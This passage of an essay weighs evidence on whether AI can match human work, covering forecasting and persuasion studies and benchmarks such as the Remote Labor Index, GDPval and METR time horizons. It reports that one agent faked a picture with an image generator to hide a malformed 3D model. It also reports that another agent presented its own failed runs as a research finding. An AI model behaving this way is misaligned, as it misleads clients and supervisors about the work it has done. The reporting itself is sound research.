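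Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI can learn this way. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small model 109 tasks from four settings, including faults in one code library and faulty queries to one financial database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. The model's success rate was 28.8 per cent with no memory of earlier tasks, 49.4 per cent when it could reread records of its earlier attempts, and 51.6 per cent when GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also updated its weights.

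This experiment is fairly good evidence against the saxophone comparison, because most of the gain came from letting the model read records of earlier attempts, much like reading the previous student's notes. However, these were full records, and Patel's complaint was about summaries. Once the model had past attempts to rely on, it also often skipped inspecting the new task and checking its own work, which updating the weights partly corrected. Most importantly, an automatic grader scored every attempt, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning work that is hard to grade.

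*Learning on the Job* (2026) comes closer to ordinary employment. It reports that AI agents get enough feedback from their normal work to learn from it, even if nobody changes their weights. Lessons that one model stored also helped other models. Patel had anticipated this advantage. People can't copy their experience into their colleagues' heads, but AI systems could pool what all their copies learn, so he thought an AI able to learn at work might soon surpass people.

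The results of the *Continual Learning Exam* are less favourable to AI. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in the same job, and the AI has to pass one to unlock the next. Later assignments draw on what it should have learned from earlier ones, such as a user's preferences or how to use a tool. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in only 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Systems could revise each failed submission once after receiving feedback, which raised the median system's score by 5.3 percentage points. Some of the failures may reflect the difficulty of the assignments more than poor learning. The test also kept every model's weights fixed, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

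Replying to Patel's first essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI's way of learning differs from people's only in degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought AI could do the same through reinforcement learning, and that although it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each experience, it was improving at both. A co-author of *AI 2027*, also replying to Patel, gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would by then be speeding up AI research.

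The results from 2026 fit Greenblatt's account better than the idea that AI can't learn on the job at all. This obstacle seems to apply only to current AI, though nobody has yet shown an AI improving at a job over six months the way Patel's editors did.

### Knowledge from workplaces and experiments

Tacit knowledge is a much smaller problem for AI that can learn at work than for AI that learns only from documents and recordings. New employees don't have this knowledge either. A newly hired accountant doesn't know which client always pays late or which manager needs to hear bad news early, and she finds out by working there. To match her, an AI needs only to learn on the job as well as a good newcomer does.

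This would still take time, because a company has to let the AI do real work while it still makes mistakes. Pooling experience between copies would help, but only where privacy concerns and regulations allow it. Otherwise, one hospital's AI might have to learn things that the AI in the next hospital has already learned. That is a large burden, similar to the one hospitals already take on whenever they train new staff.

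Some knowledge doesn't exist in any workplace yet, and people can only get it through experiments. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of drug testing and economic policy, where AI would need to interact with people or organisations to learn anything new. They argue that the social costs of such experiments put hard limits on how fast anyone can acquire knowledge, and that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale them up rapidly. In his keynote, Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and ten to fifteen years. Choosing a better drug could prevent a failed trial, but it wouldn't reveal a side effect that takes eight years to appear.

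Having to wait for trials looks like the most durable of the practical obstacles, but human researchers have to wait too. Because the wait slows the growth of everyone's knowledge, it is a strong reason to doubt that AI will cure most diseases within a few years of matching human scientists, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will match them. The same applies to inherently unpredictable things, such as the weather a year from now, which people can't predict either.

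The limit could hold AI back in some existing jobs, though. An experienced nurse has a good sense of how a frightened patient will react because she has spent her life among people. An AI without that background might have to learn this from recordings or by trying things on patients, which hospitals would rightly restrict.

### Hidden rungs on the ladder

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that what looks like the last missing rung on their "ladder of generality" may turn out to be several. Researchers often say that only one is missing, such as larger models, general-purpose agents or the ability to learn from a few examples. Language models can already learn from a few examples in their instructions, but only for a limited set of tasks. There may be no single algorithm that does this in every context, and researchers would then have to solve the problem many times.

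Patel gives an example of how long a simple-looking step can take. Training a language model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers seems obvious in hindsight, yet two years passed between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Patel thought that training a model to do someone's taxes on a computer would be much harder, because there was less data to learn from and each attempt would take hours.

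Researchers may also be pursuing the wrong ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the AI field has often concentrated on popular ideas, and that it sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If the next advance requires an unpopular idea, the large number of people now working on AI may help less than expected.

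Scott Alexander replies that even if AI needs another major breakthrough, it might not take long. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Nine years have passed since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In his version of the rule, the chance of an equally important breakthrough within the next *t* years is *t*/(*t* + 9), which is 25 per cent within three years and 50 per cent within nine. For a breakthrough as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years.

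These figures count against the claim that AI must be far from matching people because it needs a new idea. But they are very rough, because they depend on which past breakthroughs Alexander chose to count. They also assume that only one breakthrough is missing, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. If AI needed two independent breakthroughs, each with a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then would be about 6 per cent. It would be lower if researchers could not begin on the second until they had the first.

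Alexander also expects companies to keep improving language models by making them larger, and to try new ideas if that stops working. He thinks they already have plenty of proposals and would need only a few months to find one that works. That seems optimistic, given how long the field neglected neural networks. Still, steps that nobody has foreseen can only delay AI from matching everything people can do. To show that it never will, someone would need a reason to think that one of the steps is impossible.

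### Claims of mathematical impossibility

The most ambitious attempt to explain why AI might stop short of human abilities is a theorem by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist, but they argue that nobody could find it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

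Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build humanlike AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She also needs only a very modest result. Suppose there are a hundred possible behaviours and five of them are humanlike in a given situation. A program that chose at random would pick a humanlike one 5 per cent of the time, and hers has to do only slightly better. Formally, her program *A* must satisfy

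Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that are humanlike in *s*. The length of the situation's description is *n*, and ε(*n*) is the required margin over chance. The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either. The program must also fit within a fixed amount of computer memory.

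van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable. On a standard assumption in computer science, that means no method can solve it in an amount of time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. For complicated situations, the time and data needed become astronomical.

The proof works by contradiction and uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a stream of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which is true, and the mathematician Hirahara had already proved it intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist,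 and otherwise it wouldn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have a fast learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and argue that anyone who finds one very humanlike hasn't tested it critically enough. They extend the conclusion to large parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning.

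Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that Dr. Ingenia's data start out as examples of human behaviour, but the proof lets them be any data that a computer could generate efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that no fast method can learn.

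Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that AI systems have learned to sort by what they depict. The mathematics of the proof stays the same if "ImageNet" replaces "human behaviour" throughout, so the proof would also show that nobody can train a system to sort those photographs. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real data have structure that makes them easier to learn. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy contrasts these moves with the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner finds no pattern.

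To repair the proof, someone would first need a precise mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour. They would then have to show that this behaviour is hard to learn even for a system whose design suits it, as certain neural networks suit images. They could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If people use pen and paper, the intermediate steps could appear in the data and make learning easier.

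Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AI can learn to behave like a person, but his objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof that it can't. Evolution found human minds by trial and error. Defenders of the theorem could fairly reply that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, but the theorem doesn't establish how much less time and how many fewer resources an engineer's search could need.

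Landgrebe and Smith offer a different argument that AI cannot match everything people can do. They accept that the mind is physical, but argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that mathematics can model only partially. Their main concern is that such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that one history of the system, however long, may look nothing like the average over all possible histories.

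Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so almost every individual who keeps playing loses about 5 per cent a round. They argue that data about human life have a similar problem. Machine learning works reliably only when the future resembles the training data, and they say that in human affairs it never does so closely enough.

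They also reject the argument that a computer could simulate a brain, because engineers would need to know the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could ever measure. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers's emulation only needs to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and the evolutionary version of his argument doesn't involve copying a brain at all.

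Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of a brain couldn't predict an open and changing world. People can't predict it either, and they can still do their jobs, even though they have to learn from a past that differs from the future. A perfect simulation of an accountant would be as good at accountancy as she is, and the full-range view requires no more than that. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that living organisms adapt to new situations in ways that no model can capture. AI's recent success in unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 environments is evidence against this, though those environments are far simpler than an office. Landgrebe and Smith also attribute many high benchmark scores to models having seen the answers in training, but that can't explain AI proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

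Limits on formal reasoning, like those Lucas drew from Gödel's theorem, face the same difficulty. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) derives such a limit for language models but concedes that it also applies to human mathematical reasoning, if one models that reasoning as a finite formal system.

Only these mathematical arguments would establish a permanent gap between AI and people, and none of them succeeds. The other obstacles are reasons to expect a delay, and its length may depend mostly on how well AI can get feedback on its work. An AI that learns on the job can pick up tacit knowledge only if it can tell when it has done well, which is hardest in work that can't be graded automatically. Several of the delays could shrink together if AI learns to judge its own work reliably. Otherwise, it could take decades to master jobs where it takes years to tell good decisions from bad ones.

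## Whether AI alone can beat people who use AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people. An AI that learned to judge its own work might one day match an unaided accountant, but accountants don't work unaided, and by then they would have AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI alone would do much better than people who use it, except at a few tasks.

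### Tools, capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today have nearly the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and conclude that biology doesn't set the limit of human ability. They write that modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. In their view, AI would be one more tool, and every improvement in it would also make the people who use it more capable. Narayanan has since used the term "co-superintelligence" for abilities that people and AI reach together.

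History shows how far people can get by improving their tools, but because their brains stayed the same throughout, it can't show how much brains matter. A chimpanzee gains nothing from a library, and people might likewise be unable to use some of what a future AI offers them. If an AI gives an investor a correct analysis ten thousand pages long, she can accept or reject its conclusion, but she can't add much to the analysis.

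Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. They think the word "intelligence" blurs the two. A program that always picked winning shares would be extremely capable but would have no power without a brokerage account. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep capable AI systems from gaining dangerous levels of power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think such limits won't work, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals.

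The plan to withhold power from AI could fail if AI became far more persuasive than people, because it could talk someone into using their power on its behalf. Refusing it a brokerage account, for example, would achieve little if it could persuade an account holder to trade for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if worries about superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

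### How much room there is above people

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines easily beat people at chess because human brains are slow, but they think speed matters little in most other work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and leave people in charge overall.

In many other areas, "AI as Normal Technology" argues, people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains however skilled someone is, because the outcome depends partly on chance. It gives two examples, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. The prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools.

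Irreducible error is easiest to see in forecasting, where researchers often use the Brier score. To calculate it, they take the probability a forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the score she can expect is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

A forecaster's expected score has two parts, her own mistake and the irreducible error. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21, the lowest anyone can average. One who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22, and one who says 50 per cent can expect 0.25. A forecaster who is ten points off is therefore so close to the best possible score that an AI could beat her by only 0.01 on average.

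However, the "true" probability depends on what a forecaster can know. Suppose that the candidate really has a 95 per cent chance of winning in half of the races that look like this one, and a 45 per cent chance in the other half. Forecasters who can't tell the two kinds apart do best by always saying 70 per cent, which gives them an average score of 0.21, while a forecaster who can averages about 0.15. The first group would reasonably believe that they had reached the limit, and they couldn't discover their mistake from their own scores.

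Scott Alexander's 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", rejected the claim that people are near the limit of possible performance. It would be an odd coincidence if they were, since evolution didn't select people for their ability to forecast elections. Narayanan and Kapoor's general reply that September did not settle the matter.

Alexander returned to the subject, this time with numbers, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He was answering Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film takings. Such small gains by markets full of clever people might mean that there is little left to gain. Alexander replied that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict, for instance by capping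 salaries so that teams are evenly matched. The markets' Brier score in sport was only 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50 per cent, while professional forecasters did 0.13 better than that baseline on mostly geopolitical questions.

Professional forecasters average a Brier score of about 0.12, where lower is better and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Nobody knows how much of their remaining error is due to chance. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will end up far ahead of the best people.

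### The forecasting prediction

The most widely cited test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In 2025, the best model tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

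The top system came from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall that month, scoring 69.3 on an index where higher is better, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod sells its own forecasting model, which scored 67.7.

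The result depends partly on the kind of question. ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, which suits a machine that can look up many numbers. On a preliminary ranking that uses only these questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. Other questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events that call for more judgement. Cassi's system had just become the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on those as well.

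There are good reasons not to make too much of this comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones the newest AI systems answer, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare them. It concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair.

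The other reason is that entrants receive the current market price along with each platform question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether they improved on it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, and 442 did worse than the market price. None clearly did better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A program that copied the price would have done roughly as well as either, so their tie on these questions is weak evidence that AI has matched human judgement.

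Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. The table shows the bot team's score against the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
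|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was tiny compared with how much scores varied from question to question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 per cent of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

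The prediction about forecasting has held so far. AI has caught up with trained people but has not meaningfully outperformed them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also requires AI to stay at roughly this level, and two close seasons can't show that it will. The bots went from a heavy defeat to a near tie in about a year, which is consistent with them being about to level off or about to clearly outperform people.

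Neither contest quite makes the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor care about. The superforecasters of 2024 had, at best, the AI of 2024 to help them. Prediction markets come closer, since anyone can bet in them and use whatever AI they like. ForecastBench entrants have failed to beat the market price, which counts in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour. On the other side, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The claim may be true, but founders whose AI lost money have less reason to report their results.

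AI also has known weaknesses on unusual questions. In November, researchers told Alexander for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the risk of a market crash. Such questions matter most to someone choosing a policy.

Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. For example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Because their error keeps going in the same direction, it doesn't look irreducible.

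Even if Alexander is right about the ceiling, the practical gain may be modest. He imagines a market that gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen, and estimates that the best possible AI's forecast would be between 54 and 62 per cent. That improvement would be worth a lot of money to a hedge fund, but most voters would never notice it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't define "meaningfully", so the two sides could agree on every forecasting score and still dispute who was right.

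### The persuasion prediction

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

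The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for random members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and about 13 for AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI, and their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the experiments with lay persuaders and debaters, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

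The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

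At human speed, AI argued no better than trained people, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that people have little left to learn about arguing. But they also thought that human slowness rarely matters outside tasks like chess, and in these conversations AI's advantage came entirely from its speed.

Their prediction, however, was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment came closer to testing this. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

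Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed similar evidence from a test in which AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. A donor who learns what her money will do may be acting on her own values, even if she ends up slightly poorer. By that standard, a £1 donation is weaker evidence than the £20 donation they had discounted.

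People may also be harder to persuade when more money is at stake. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person didn't change how they split the money. However, advice is gentler than a fundraising appeal, and most participants were dividing money they would never receive.

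The prediction about self-interest has therefore not been disproved, partly because it is so hard to test. A real test would have an AI try to talk people out of their savings or into handing over an important password, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that if the losses are real. Evidence may have to come from fraud cases instead. The reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker, because trained people were clearly not near the limit of persuasion in text conversations about policy.

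Outside the laboratory, AI's advantage has been much harder to find. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

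The study didn't include human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI beats them. It does show that persuasion depends heavily on getting people to spend time on an argument, which a chatbot can't force its users to do. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world.

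This is good evidence for separating capability from power. AI can win an argument with almost anyone who agrees to have one, but that has not yet given it much influence. Its influence could grow if people start to rely on AI for advice on everything, because they would then start the conversations themselves.

### What the human partner adds

Narayanan and Kapoor make their biggest concession on chess. They write that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. But for some years after a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a program could still beat the program alone.

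Alexander uses handicaps to show that both sides in the early matches were far from perfect play, even though the matches were close. In 1997, a head start of one pawn was enough to put the human champion back in front. By 2026, computers could give away the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, so the champions of 1997 must have been at least that far from perfect. In forecasting, where AI and people are nearly tied, both could also be far from perfect. AI will probably improve more slowly at forecasting than at chess, because a chess program can play itself millions of times, while a forecaster has to wait for events such as elections.

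Chess also shows a problem with comparing AI to people who use AI. Anyone with access to an AI can copy its answer, so people who use AI never have to give worse answers than AI alone. They can lose only by being slower or more expensive, or by overruling the AI when it was right. AI therefore can't outthink people who use it, almost by definition, and this would be true even if the people contributed nothing. The important question for anyone's job is how much worse the result would be without that person.

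Researchers could measure what people add to AI in forecasting by entering a third team in the Metaculus contest, made up of professionals who see the best bots' forecasts before giving their own. The professionals would be adding something if their team beat the bots, but if it only matched them, they would be adding nothing, like the chess player. They could also make the forecasts worse. For example, a professional who lowers a bot's correct forecast of 70 per cent to 60 worsens the expected score by 0.01.

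To improve on a good AI, a person generally has to have information it lacks or notice its mistakes. A chess player has no such information, because the program has the full position. An auditor who distrusts a client because of something he said over lunch does, as do most people who deal with colleagues and customers all day. The auditor would lose much of that advantage if companies let AI listen to such conversations.

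## How much cognitive work AI can do now

Forecasting elections and arguing about policy are a small part of what people do for a living. Researchers have also tested AI on whole pieces of paid work, where it does much worse than you would expect from its exam scores but is improving quickly. These tests cover only work done on a computer, so they are relevant to the accountant's ledgers but not to her trips to the warehouse.

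### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. The researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. They collected 550 samples this way, added a few from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checks. The projects range from architecture to video games. The median one had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

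An AI agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer started from. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They don't use a checklist, because Mazeika and colleagues found that work could meet every item on one and still fall below professional standards. The judges agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time.

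When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of its 240 projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the best score achievable today is probably higher.

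Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs the index with Scale AI, had also improved the setup. Agents could now operate a desktop with more than thirty professional programs, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, not much less than the median freelancer charged. Businesses could make the same improvements, so the higher score is still a fair guide to what AI can do.

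Even the better results had obvious flaws. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but it had crude, rounded prongs. On another project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it faked a picture with an image generator.

An AI judge would miss a fake like that unless it could open and inspect the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. This is a problem for the idea that AI graders will soon train models to do work that can't be checked automatically, because the grader and the model it grades lack the same skills.

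The index by Mazeika and colleagues excludes projects that involve physical labour or dealing with people, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. These exclusions probably make the index easier than freelancing as a whole. But it contains a lot of design, video and audio work and relatively little of the writing and programming that AI does best, so AI could score low on the index and still do much better at ordinary office work.

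### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval test, released a month before the Remote Labor Index, takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compared the results from AI and people without knowing which was which, and judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the human professional's in just under half of the tasks.

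Two tests of paid work published a few weeks apart gave very different scores, nearly 50 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The main reason seems to be that GDPval consists largely of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching for information, while the Remote Labor Index uses complete projects. But Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. For example, a test of this kind could include preparing a tax return with all the documents supplied, but not the two weeks an accountant might spend getting those documents from the client.

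In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a newer rival to GDPval with 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, chip design and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it did badly at software engineering. Their approach to choosing tasks differs from GDPval's. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they expect the best models to matter most in a few fields and think many tasks already don't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. GDPx can therefore help someone decide which model to buy, but it can't show how much of human work AI can do.

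Staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, gave AI models tasks they regularly do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and held the models to the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

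A supervisor would have to understand the subject to catch some of the mistakes. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A score of 65 per cent also doesn't mean that AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

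In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch had partly automated it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the test will always consist of things AI can't do, so a reader who looks only at the overall result could miss a lot of progress.

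### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. METR pays professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

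P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* determines how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter.

In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She put that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about twelve. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and in January she had predicted that they would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this prediction was much too cautious.

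The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The best models have improved since then, so "more than 16 hours" is about as precise as a current estimate for those tasks can be. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks.

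Outsiders who checked METR's statistics found the trend in time horizons more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, including attempts where they failed. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

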